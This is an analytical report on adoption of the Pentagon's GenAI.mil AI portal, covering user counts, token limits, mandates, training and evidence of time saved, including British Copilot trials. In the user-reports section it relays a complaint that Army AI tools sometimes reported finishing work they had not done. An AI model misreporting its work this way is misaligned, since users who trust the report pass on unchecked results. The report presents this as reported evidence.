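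The weekly average of 180,000 sessions was also lower than the pace since the launch. Five weeks at that rate would produce 900,000 sessions, but the running total was already more than 1.1 million. People must have used agents more in the first weeks, when they were new, and less later. Even if a different person started every session, at most 180,000 people a week were using agents in April, about one in seven of those who had tried the portal.

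### The Army runs out of tokens

In May 2026 the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens for generative AI. A token is a piece of a word, and suppliers bill for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. By mid-June the Army had used up its supply. Researchers and engineers at its Combat Capabilities Development Command were asked by email to cut back, according to Suhy (2026) in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* reports that Wired verified an internal email confirming that the limits had returned. It was still uncertain whether the Army would have more tokens after 1 October.

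The tokens that ran short were for Ask Sage, a commercial service that gives access to models from several companies, not for GenAI.mil. Ask Sage runs the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which the Army opened in May 2025, seven months before GenAI.mil. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes a separate system with its own web address, hosted in the Army's cloud and sold by token-based subscription. The Army pays for it under a contract with a $49 million ceiling and a five-year ordering period.

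The Army's running out of Ask Sage tokens is not evidence of how busy GenAI.mil was, because prompts sent to Gemini on GenAI.mil did not draw on the Ask Sage supply. Suhy, chief technology officer of the contractor Greystones Group, argues that the Army ran out because adoption had succeeded, starting from the June claim that nearly half of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI. That claim was about GenAI.mil, though the department's general push for AI may well have raised demand for both services.

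The reported size of the pool cannot be right either if the pool was meant to supply the whole Army. Both articles give an annual "enterprise pack" of 100 million tokens and an allowance of 200,000 tokens per user per month. At that rate, 100 million tokens would last 500 people for one month, or about 42 people for a year. The figure also doesn't fit the contract. If the Army spent $49 million evenly over five years and got only 100 million tokens a year, each token would cost about ten cents, and a one-page memo of 400 tokens would cost about $40. The most plausible explanation is that 100 million was the size of one pack and the Army had bought many, though it may have been the share of a single command.

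The allowance did little to protect the pool, whatever its size, because users who ran out got more tokens automatically. Users can run out easily, since a 200-page report can come to more than 100,000 tokens, and in a long chat the model normally has to reprocess the earlier messages each time the user adds a new one. Suhy adds that people who used too little of their allowance reportedly received emails encouraging them to use more. In his view, the Army measured adoption by consumption and then praised itself for using up a limited supply quickly.

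That criticism is fair, but Suhy makes a similar mistake. He treats heavy use at the research command as evidence that AI had reached the people who could get the most value from it. Writing and testing code consumes far more tokens than correspondence, but so does repeatedly pasting the same long file into a chat, and readers can't tell the two apart from a token total.

The Army's experience shows that many of its people were using generative AI outside GenAI.mil months after the Army made the portal its preferred platform. Some of Mazol's half a million power users may be among them.

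### Computing capacity

Suhy compares the Army's pack with the department's wartime consumption, which Breaking Defense put at about 20 billion tokens a day during Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day US campaign against Iran in 2026. At that rate, 100 million tokens would last about seven minutes. Most of this use was probably outside GenAI.mil. The portal handled roughly 440,000 prompts a day in its first three months, so each prompt would have had to use about 45,000 tokens, or about 70 pages of text, to reach 20 billion. Stanley mentioned an eightfold surge in daily AI data consumption during the operation in his statement to Congress, in a passage on the systems that helped commanders choose targets.

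These systems and the office chatbots use the same scarce kinds of chips and data centers, which is why Stanley's warning in September covered both the department and industry. He worried mainly about inference, the computing needed each time a trained model answers a request. Training a model takes a large amount of computing once, but the total used for inference grows with every prompt. A large model also generally needs more computing for each token than a small one, so he called for models sized to the task.

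Suhy proposes software that automatically matches each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. But the software has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has answered it, and when the estimate is wrong, the user gets a worse answer and may not notice. Suhy would also set limits by type of work rather than by person, and hold back a reserve for emergencies, so that a shortage would affect slide decks before war planning.

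The other remedy is to increase computing supply. In May Stanley described a plan called the AI Arsenal, with national computing centers of 100 megawatts or more on federal land, regional centers of at least 10 megawatts, and portable units of up to one megawatt for the field. Meanwhile, the department would use capacity that companies already have. The national centers are meant for training models on classified data, so they would do little directly for an unclassified office tool. Marcuse, writing for CNAS, also thinks that demand for tokens far exceeds any likely government supply, and wants the department to move from government-only data centers to truly commercial ones. His employer, Google, would obviously benefit.

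### The records that would settle it

The department could probably resolve most of these uncertainties quickly. Staff log in with an identity card, so the portal should be able to distinguish one person from another. A weekly count of the different people who logged in, and of those who sent at least one prompt, would confirm or refute Stanley's figure of 2 million. The number of days each person used the portal in a month would confirm or refute Mazol's claim about power users. The median number of prompts per weekly user would show how much a typical user does, which the average of two a week does not show.

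For agents, the useful records are when each was last used and how many people other than its builder have used it. Token counts by model and type of task would show how much of the demand smaller models could handle. Suhy calls for records of this kind, by user, task and model, and wants managers to see them in near real time. The department has publicly released only rounded running totals, mostly in speeches and on social media, and its officials have not given a prompt count since June.

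## Orders, publicity and training: why staff log in

When Defense Department staff turned on their work computers on 9 December 2025, they found a pop-up with a GenAI.mil logo, a slogan about victory and innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI." DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* quotes a senior Army official whose office wondered whether someone had hacked its computers. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that some Pentagon employees suspected a cybersecurity test. Security offices often send staff fake messages like this to see who clicks.

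Hegseth answered the doubts the same day with a message to the whole workforce and a video on social media. Posters around the Pentagon showed him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam in the Army recruiting poster. Several officials told DefenseScoop they had known for months that the portal was coming but had not expected it to arrive like this.

The campaign helps explain how GenAI.mil reached half a million users within a week. The link was on people's screens, and anyone with the department's identity card could follow it. The cumulative count may still include people who clicked only to check whether the message was genuine.

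### How far Hegseth's message was an order

"I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it," Hegseth wrote, and he wanted staff to build the tool into their work immediately. A defense secretary's "I expect" is more than a suggestion. But in the memo, which Arroyo published in full, Hegseth set no deadline, threatened no penalty and asked nobody to report who had logged in.

Staff disagreed about whether they had to use GenAI.mil. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the portal came with a "department-level mandate", while earlier AI programs had felt more optional. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said "I don't feel forced to use it", and decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for. Later accounts also differ. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*, Hegseth required staff to use generative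 AI in their daily work. Lopez, writing for the department nine months after the launch, recalled an email "inviting" staff to try Gemini.

If the defense secretary was ordering staff to use the portal, hardly anyone can have enforced the order. By Mazol's September figure, 1.3 million of the department's 3 million people had never used it. Even if the true total was 2 million users, a million people had not used the portal after nine months.

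### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) released its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 12 January, three days after Hegseth signed it. In this six-page memo he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He addressed it to senior leaders, military commanders and the heads of defense agencies, not to the whole workforce.

The strategy is built around seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary and Michael every month. A first demonstration with real users was due within six months.

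| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help to plan campaigns and manage battles, including strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, not years |
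| Project Grant | Intelligence | Change how the United States deters its adversaries |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give all 3 million staff the leading AI models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy agents quickly and securely |

GenAI.mil was the only project the public already knew about, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* noted. The plan to extend it to classified networks was new.

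The 3 million in the strategy is the number of people who should have access. Hegseth set no target for how many should use the portal, or how often. But he told leaders to treat "adoption rates as decisive variables", and he ordered the CDAO to create measures of usage and "mission impact". Those measures would be the main basis for deciding which AI projects to fund and which to drop.

This gives the CDAO a strong interest in a high user count, since it runs the portal, designs the measure and may lose money if the count is low. Measuring impact as well is a sensible safeguard, but impact is much harder to measure than logins, which a computer counts automatically. The numbers that officials have quoted in public are mostly counts of users, prompts and agents.

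The monthly reports also bear on the conflict between Stanley and Mazol. Hegseth specified only that they should focus on speed, but they probably also included the number of GenAI.mil users. If Michael's office was getting a new total each month, his deputy had little reason in late September to quote a total from early July. This counts somewhat against the idea that Mazol's 1.7 million was merely out of date, though officials do repeat old numbers in speeches.

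Hegseth also put pressure on commanders. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name someone to lead AI integration. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new emphasis on AI and the CDAO's move into Michael's office sent "strong signals to the department". Many staff would probably find a commander who has received those signals more persuasive than an email from Hegseth.

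### The services choose a platform

The services followed within weeks, though on different terms. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a January message to the whole force, authorized all Marines, civilians and contractors with government equipment to use GenAI.mil. It moved general-purpose use onto the portal but still allowed Marines to use other approved systems, such as the Army's chatbot CamoGPT. Units needed permission from headquarters to buy or build other tools.

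The Navy was stricter. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memo of 28 January that gave every command until 30 April to move to GenAI.mil. Commands had 15 days to report every other generative AI tool they had or planned, and the owners of those tools would hear within 45 days about merging them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil was now the "mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy. The department includes the Marine Corps, so the memo presumably narrowed the freedom Marines had received a week earlier.

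The Navy's order mainly governs which system staff use. It bars a command from running its own chatbot, but a sailor who never uses generative AI does not obviously disobey it.

The Army kept its alternatives to GenAI.mil. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026), thousands of people reportedly used CamoGPT every day, and the Army's separate workspace offered more than 23 commercial models. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, told staff in a message that GenAI.mil was an addition to the tools they already had.

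Air Force users had less choice, because NIPRGPT closed three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. The Air Force had planned to keep NIPRGPT running into 2026. A spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* that more than 700,000 people from across the department had used it. When GenAI.mil opened, many people had therefore already tried a chatbot at work and were about to lose it. If all of them had moved to GenAI.mil, they would have made up nearly two-thirds of its 1.1 million users in early February. The real share must have been smaller, since the 700,000 is a cumulative count that includes people who tried NIPRGPT once in 2024.

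Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* also gives the 700,000 figure, which undermines the official starting point of 80,000 users. Michael's 80,000 for December 2025 was far too low, unless he meant only current users, in which case he should not have compared it with a cumulative 1.5 million. Measured from 700,000, the number of people who had tried generative AI at work roughly doubled by June, which is still fast growth for six months but far less than the nineteenfold increase his figures imply.

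### Moving GAMECHANGER onto the portal

Users of the policy search tool GAMECHANGER had even less time to adjust. On 23 June 2026 the CDAO announced that it would support the old application for only three more days. One of Stanley's reasons was that users would be more likely to see notices about changes. On the day of the closure, the CDAO said in a revised notice that GenAI.mil would at first have only a test version of the search, with the full version due later in the summer.

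Anyone who relied on GAMECHANGER now had to visit GenAI.mil, whether or not they wanted a chatbot. The CDAO planned to connect the policy documents to Gemini first, so a policy search on the portal may well count as a prompt to a model. If so, Mazol's total probably included people who came only to search for policies, so excluding them could not be the reason that total was lower than Stanley's.

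### Michael's explanation

Michael told a Hudson Institute audience in June that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what they could use them for. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said, according to DefenseScoop. He said people already used AI at home, so the department only had to put it in front of them. It then studied how they used it and shared the useful examples.

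Good evidence supports part of this. Capt. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that Marines had no service-wide tool before GenAI.mil. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, so a soldier could reasonably have wondered what was allowed. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, cites Brookings research attributing slow federal adoption partly to a risk-averse culture. Clear permission from senior leaders can make staff in such a culture more willing to use AI.

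The department already had rules, since the Marine Corps message refers to departmental and Navy guidance on generative AI from 2023. The launch did not make them much clearer. More than a week later, DefenseScoop's sources still had no comprehensive guide to the portal, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. About half a million people had logged in by then, so clear rules cannot have drawn them. A better explanation is that the portal was a single approved site that could handle routine paperwork, and that its advertising featured the defense secretary's face.

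### Training, a task force and a contest

The CDAO promised free training for all employees at the launch, and Lopez pointed beginners to an online training page, but an Air Force leader complained to DefenseScoop of "zero" training. In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that the program had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 of its 1.2 million users. A month later Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and there was a waiting list. Even if all 50,000 had finished the course, they would have been only about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he cited.

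Some of the others probably taught themselves. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes a memo that pointed Navy staff to free courses from LinkedIn and Google and to lectures at the Naval Postgraduate School. Most people must have started using GenAI.mil without formal training from the program, so training explains little of the growth. If the course was voluntary, as Michael's remark that "people want to learn" suggests, the waiting list shows that tens of thousands of staff were interested enough to give up time for it.

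The GenAI.mil Task Force works on a much smaller scale. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CDAO announced it in May as a 180-day pilot under two captains, Anthony McHugh of the Air Force and Ryan Hetrick of the Army. It places technical experts in operational units to fit AI into the units' existing work. This may turn occasional users into regular ones, but helping a few units adds little to a total in the millions.

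The Navy also turned AI use into a competition. In a March memo, its chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, and its chief data and AI officer, Stuart Wagner, wrote that the bottleneck "is no longer capability — it is adoption speed". They launched an AI Efficiency Challenge with a scoreboard and recognition for those who save the most time. Entrants time a routine task without AI and then with it, check the quality, and log the result on a Navy website.

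Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the Department of the Navy used GenAI.mil more per head than any other part of the department, but he gave no figures. The Navy's stricter order may be one reason, though the contest, the courses and the kind of work people do could also matter. The portal's overall growth sped up around the Navy's 30 April deadline, but the deadline was probably not the main cause, because most of that increase in the published totals came after late May, when commands should already have moved to the portal.

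### What a user count means under pressure

Staff may log in because the tool is available, because leaders encourage it, because someone orders them to, or because their previous tool is gone. The documents support the first two explanations most strongly. From the first day, staff had access to a chatbot approved for sensitive paperwork, and the department advertised it heavily.

The evidence that orders made staff log in is weaker than the word "mandate" suggests. Hegseth told everyone to use the portal but attached no consequences, and the Navy's deadline applied to commands rather than individuals. Lack of choice clearly affected people who had depended on NIPRGPT or GAMECHANGER, and Navy commands that had their own tools. It explains much less of the portal's use in the Army, and everyone could still write a memo without AI.

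Pressure to log in raises the cumulative user count more easily than it raises regular use, because one login is enough to satisfy a supervisor. The count of 1.7 million is therefore good evidence that the department made the portal known, but weak evidence that staff find it useful. Regular use is better evidence of usefulness, though not perfect, because Hegseth asked for that too.

These orders set only one deadline for moving to the portal, the Navy's 30 April, which had passed almost five months before Stanley gave his figure. An order for everyone to log in by a certain date could in principle produce 2 million users in one week, but it would also have raised Mazol's total to at least 2 million.

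Leaders can reasonably answer that this is how large organizations adopt useful tools. Offices often switched to email and online forms this way, with an announcement from the top and an end date for the old system. Waiting for people to discover a better tool themselves is slow, and many never do. A single platform also needs only one security review and one set of courses. DefenseScoop's reporting from the first week supports this argument. Some troops had never used the military's older models, and the heavy advertising made more people aware of GenAI.mil. Some had been doing administrative work on public chatbots, and one official worried that sensitive information could leak. Moving them to an approved system was worthwhile for that reason alone.

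Experience in business also suggests that providing a tool is not enough to get people to use it. Rogelberg cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand. Only 9 percent of workers trusted the technology with complex tasks, so some of those who avoided it may have been using good judgment, and their avoidance is not necessarily a reason for managers to push harder. Pressure makes sense if the tool is useful, but the number of people who log in under pressure does not show whether it is.

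## Does it save time or improve the work?

The most specific official claim about time saved comes from Michael's talk at the Hudson Institute in June. DefenseScoop quotes him speaking as an employee who has to report to Congress every year. The employee loads "all the papers" into the AI and gets a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of "staffing time". Michael named no report and did not explain where the two numbers came from, so it is unclear whether they describe a real case or are round figures chosen as an illustration. The department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

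Going from 200 hours to five cuts the time by 97.5 percent. But Michael was describing a draft, and someone still has to compare it with the papers and correct it. If that took another 40 hours, the total would be 45 hours, still a saving of 77.5 percent. Checking and correcting would have to take 195 hours to cancel the saving.

The 200-hour figure is the less reliable of the two. In the Pentagon, "staffing" a document often means sending it to other offices for comment and approval. If Michael's 200 hours included those rounds and his five hours did not, he was comparing the whole job with one part of it. Someone also has to collect the papers before loading them, which may be much of the work. An employee without AI would probably start from last year's report rather than from scratch.

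Even at face value, the claim covers a small part of the department's work. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to government audit figures that Rogelberg cites. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 131 full-time employees. If each report needed 40 hours of checking, that would fall to about 104. Any visible difference GenAI.mil makes to a workforce of 3 million must therefore come mainly from everyday paperwork.

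### "The best report we've written"

Glassman told a similar story at a conference in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A team that had lost people owed Congress a report, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report either.

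The team judged its own work from memory, for the boss who had told it to use the tool. Glassman cited no opinion from the report's readers in Congress. He also didn't say how many hours the work took, and "about a week" means little unless we know how many people worked on the report and how long it took in other years. Still, the team knew its earlier reports well, and a short-staffed office could easily have turned in something worse than usual. The story is decent evidence that the tool helped a depleted team meet its deadline, but much weaker evidence that the writing improved.

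Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with PCs. He has a point about the department as a whole, but a single task is easy to time, and an annual report is among the easiest to compare with earlier ones. The CDAO will struggle to measure "mission impact", as Hegseth ordered, if senior officials don't expect to have numbers.

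### Days to minutes at Fort Bragg

Collins cites a LinkedIn post by Michael's office saying that the GenAI.mil Task Force sent members to the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to cut workflows "from days to minutes". She describes the time saving as the purpose of the visit, not a measured result, and doesn't name any workflow.

"Days" and "minutes" may measure different things. A request that needs 20 minutes of work but sits in inboxes for three days takes days to complete. Software that moves it along faster shortens the wait but may save none of the 20 minutes. A commander may care more about the wait, but a shorter wait should not be counted as staff hours saved.

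A better-described case from the same division involves Maven Smart System, a different military data platform that includes language models. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* reports that Warrant Officer Charles Davis, an intelligence battalion's chief maintenance officer, used it to build several tools. They combine records on people, equipment and property to show in real time how ready the unit is to deploy. The division must be able to go anywhere in the world within 18 hours. Maj. Brandon Smith, the battalion's executive officer, said the tools had reduced "monotonous staff work", but the article gives no figure for the time saved.

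The tools have begun to spread to the brigade above, which suggests people other than their inventor find them useful. But much of the benefit may come from linking databases, which doesn't require generative AI, and none of this is evidence about GenAI.mil.

### 300,000 job descriptions in a week

The Army made a bigger claim in 2025 for its separate workspace. Gabriele Chiulli, one of its technology chiefs, said the workspace had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The U.S. Army article, which its full headline credits to the AI platform, estimates that a person would take about ten minutes over each, or 50,000 hours in all. It converts this to 5.7 years, which assumes the person works day and night. An employee working a normal 2,080-hour year would need 24 years, so the conversion understates the claimed saving.

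The ten-minute figure is an assumption about how long a human review would take, and the article doesn't mention any human review of the AI's versions. Reviewing each one for even a minute would have taken 5,000 hours, or 125 people working full-time for that week. If nobody read them, the Army was comparing human-reviewed descriptions with unreviewed ones.

### What users report

There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of GenAI.mil's users. The available evidence consists of scattered individual accounts from people whom officials chose to praise or reporters managed to reach.

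Several accounts are favorable. Shaele Baker, who handles purchasing at a Navy weapons range, told SIGNAL Media that AI had let her small team work "as if we were 30% larger". She had used it to write software for approving purchases. Once the AI has written the software, the time savings come from an ordinary program that behaves the same way every time. The 30% figure is Baker's estimate of her own project's success, but purchasing records should show whether the team now processes more orders per person.

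Hudgins, the Google manager, is also an Air Force reserve officer. He told AFCEA that administrative tasks took him two to three hours a day and that generative AI was "chipping away" at them. He did not say how much time it had saved him.

In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, Mike Pierce, an operations officer in the division, described using AI to summarize meetings and large documents, which saves time, but said the final products still need human refinement. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) similarly objects that a model may miss what matters to the audience of a routine document. Someone who attended a meeting knows, for example, which remark displeased the general. If the officer has to add such details, a summary may save less time than it seems to.

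The Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge should produce better evidence, since entrants must time a task with and without AI and check the quality. Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, a senior chief in a helicopter squadron, had found several ways to save time in the first week and "brought the numbers to prove it". In the outlet's *Navy CTO*, he also insists on comparing results with "the previous baseline", which neither Michael nor Glassman did.

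But the contest rewards the largest savings, so people whose experiments failed have no reason to enter. Large savings can also occur by chance. If AI made no difference to a task, and the time it took varied randomly between attempts with a standard deviation of 25 percent, about one entrant in six would still record a saving of 35 percent or more. People also tend to be faster the second time they do something, with or without AI.

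The harshest complaint comes from an Army employee whom Wired quoted anonymously. The employee called the Army's tools unreliable and said they occasionally reported finishing work they had not done (Weisberger, 2026, *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn’t*). This is one person's experience, and the article is about Ask Sage, the service whose tokens ran out.

An error of this kind is worse than a clumsy draft because the output may not show it. If a model is asked to check 40 entries, checks 30 and reports that all 40 are fine, the user can discover the gap only by repeating the work. That takes up most of the time saved, but a user who trusts the report passes on ten unchecked entries. Something similar happened with VECTOR, a soldier-made tool that was described as using past promotion data to help troops prepare for promotion boards. Army officials told DefenseScoop that it did not have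 access to that sensitive data.

Some documents lose value when AI writes them, even if it writes them well. A commentary in Small Wars Journal argues that leaders who use AI overwhelmingly for personnel matters give subordinates the impression that their needs are not a priority. An award nomination drafted in two minutes may read better than one that took an hour, but soldiers also value the time someone spent writing it.

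### A war game and an abstract

The Army War College has tested a generative AI tool on a harder job than paperwork. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong war game in May 2025 in which staff used Donovan, a commercial system for military planning. When users asked how long a force would take to move, Donovan gave a guess based on its data instead of calculating the answer. It also reasoned poorly about geography and retained little from earlier exchanges unless users managed it closely. Donovan did not improve because the contract paid for licenses but not for fixing these faults.

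Wilcox and Pfaff argue that if planning is itself valuable to the people who do it, taking them out of it reduces the benefit. The same point applies to office work. An analyst who spends weeks on a report to Congress may notice that a program is in trouble. With a chatbot, the analyst could produce an equally good report in five hours but learn less, and evaluating only the report would not reveal the difference.

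Their article also contains a rare piece of GenAI.mil's output that anyone can check. Eight days after the launch, Gemini wrote the abstract through the portal, and one of the two men lightly edited it. The abstract accurately summarizes the comparison with early tanks and aircraft, the main faults in Donovan and the case for war gaming, and it invents nothing. But summarizing a short article is one of the easiest tasks for a language model, and the person checking the abstract had helped write the article.

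### Trials in British government offices

British government departments ran larger and more careful tests from late 2024. They gave staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds a language model into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers twelve organizations. Among them, the Department for Business and Trade studied its own users more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions published its results in early 2026 in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*.

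| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve organizations, September–December 2024 | 20,000 licenses, 7,115 survey replies | None | Users' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Trade ministry, October–December 2024 | 1,000 licenses, 300 diaries | Six colleagues questioned, five given test tasks | Diaries, interviews, timed tasks with blind scoring | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |
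| Work and pensions ministry, October 2024–March 2025 | 3,549 staff, 1,716 survey replies | 2,535 non-users | Survey answers | 19 minutes saved a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from a multiple-choice question that asked users to pick a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The Government Digital Service itself warns readers to treat such self-reported figures with care.

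About 36 percent of license holders answered, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2 percent of them had not used it at all, while usage data show that about a fifth of all license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The true average was therefore probably below 26 minutes. It would be about nine if everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, but some of them surely found Copilot useful.

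Users reported saving the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes, and only nine minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. Policy teams had more trouble because Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources, and a report to Congress on a contested program is closer to their work than to scheduling.

The work and pensions ministry improved on this by also surveying people without Copilot. The 19 minutes apply to staff in central offices, because the trial left out frontline staff such as those in job centers (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*). In the same trial, 73 percent of users said the quality of their work had improved. But the ministry did not assign licenses at random and had no measurements from before the trial (Smith, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*), so people who got a license may have been faster or more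 enthusiastic to begin with.

The trade ministry assigned about 30 percent of its licenses at random and gave the rest to volunteers. For one week, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as lost if a user threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was there, an adjustment that the Pentagon's claims lack. For example, ten minutes spent generating a picture that nobody needed counted as minus ten minutes.

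After this adjustment, users still saved a little time on most tasks, and the most on written work, but scheduling and generating images took longer. The ministry also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do set tasks, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Users with Copilot made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correction, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

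The trial found no evidence of higher productivity, but it does not rule out a small gain. The finding is based partly on six colleagues without Copilot who had noticed no improvement in the people around them. A colleague would hardly notice if someone saved 20 minutes a day. Eleven people doing set tasks are also too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Its data show that 64 percent of license holders used Copilot at least once in an average week, and 68 percent did in the best week. These were office workers, most of whom had volunteered, and Copilot was built into programs they already had open. To reach Stanley's 2 million users in a week, or two-thirds of the Pentagon's staff, GenAI.mil would have to match that peak with a workforce that spends far less time at desks.

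Australia's government also tried Copilot. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, users had to verify and edit what it wrote, which canceled some of the time saved, and up to 7 percent said it added time to their activities. Quality improved less than speed.

### Why minutes saved may not show up in output

To estimate how much time AI saved them, users have to guess how long the task would have taken without it, which few people know precisely even for tasks they do often. Drafting with AI also feels easier, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time. They may leave out the minutes they spent rewording a request, and are even more likely to leave out the time a supervisor later spends correcting the result.

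Even if AI saves time, workers may not finish more work. A saving of twenty-six minutes a day usually comes two or three minutes at a time, which is hard to use for anything else. If a document waits a week for a signature, drafting it faster doesn't get it out sooner. Rogelberg reports that Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but found modest or no productivity gains, which they attributed to too few companies using AI.

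Output can also be the wrong measure. Congress decides how many reports the Pentagon owes it, so a team that halves the time it spends on each one will still deliver the same number. Measuring the benefit would require counting the hours spent on the reports and finding out what the team did with the hours it saved.

### How far results from 2024 apply

The models on GenAI.mil are far better than those in the British trials, which ended by March 2025. Poor slides from 2024 are weak evidence of what Gemini or ChatGPT produces in late 2026. Donovan's guesswork is weak evidence too, because current models can write and run a short program to do a calculation wherever the software allows it. If these were the only results available, it would be reasonable to expect larger savings now.

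The tools differ too. Transcribing or summarizing meetings was the most common use recorded in the trade ministry's diaries, and Copilot could do this because it was built into Teams and could access the user's files. GenAI.mil is a separate website where users mostly have to supply their own material. But it also offers deep research and agents, which can handle longer tasks than a Copilot user would have attempted in 2024.

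The weaknesses in how people estimate their own time savings don't depend on the model, so they still apply. The time spent checking is harder to predict. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which should reduce the time needed to find them. But the remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious, and people who have seen 50 good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely.

### A test the department could run

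A good test needs two similar groups, one with the tool and one without. On the unclassified network, it's too late to create them by withholding access, because everyone already has it. But the department could still do so with the frontier models planned for the classified networks, by opening them to half of the participating offices, chosen by lottery, and to the other half three months later. No office would lose anything it has, and a rollout across many offices will probably happen in stages anyway.

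The lottery should pick whole offices, because colleagues share drafts and tips. Each office would log the hours spent on a few common types of document, starting a month before the test and continuing until it ends. The log has to include everyone who works on a document, including the supervisor who corrects it and the other offices that comment on it. Analysts should compare all the offices that received access with all those still waiting, whether or not staff used the tool. Comparing only keen users with the rest would bring back the bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

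To measure quality, experienced staff from elsewhere would grade the finished documents without knowing how the offices had produced them. They would check a sample of factual statements against the source papers and score how useful each document was to its intended reader. Blind grading is feasible, since 61 percent of managers in an Australian survey could not confidently identify Copilot's work, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. Graders could guess which documents involved AI, and if they were right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't really blind.

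The smaller the saving, the more documents a test needs to detect it. If the hours spent on similar documents have a standard deviation of half the average, the test would need about 400 documents in each group to detect a 10 percent saving and about 100 to detect a 20 percent saving. These numbers give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. In practice the test would need somewhat more, because documents from the same office resemble each other.

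A saving as large as Michael's 77.5 percent would be far easier to confirm. On the same assumptions, fewer than ten reports in each group would be enough to detect it. The department could run this test on the unclassified network by taking 20 recurring reports to Congress, letting ten randomly chosen teams use GenAI.mil, and comparing their hours with those of the other ten. If the teams kept last year's hours for the same reports, the department could use them to help correct for differences in length.

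The Navy could improve its existing contest at little cost by picking some commands at random and requiring them to log every attempt, including the ones where AI was slower. The average would then begin to show whether AI saves time. Half the attempts should begin with AI and half without, so that practice doesn't always favor the AI.

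## Security reviews, audits and oversight by Congress

ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach GenAI.mil, including months of security testing. It arrived nearly two months after the date that Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in June in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Nextgov did not report what caused the delay.

### What happens before a model joins the portal

A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. This means finding enough computing capacity, keeping track of users and their security conditions, gathering the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in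 or the model could get out.

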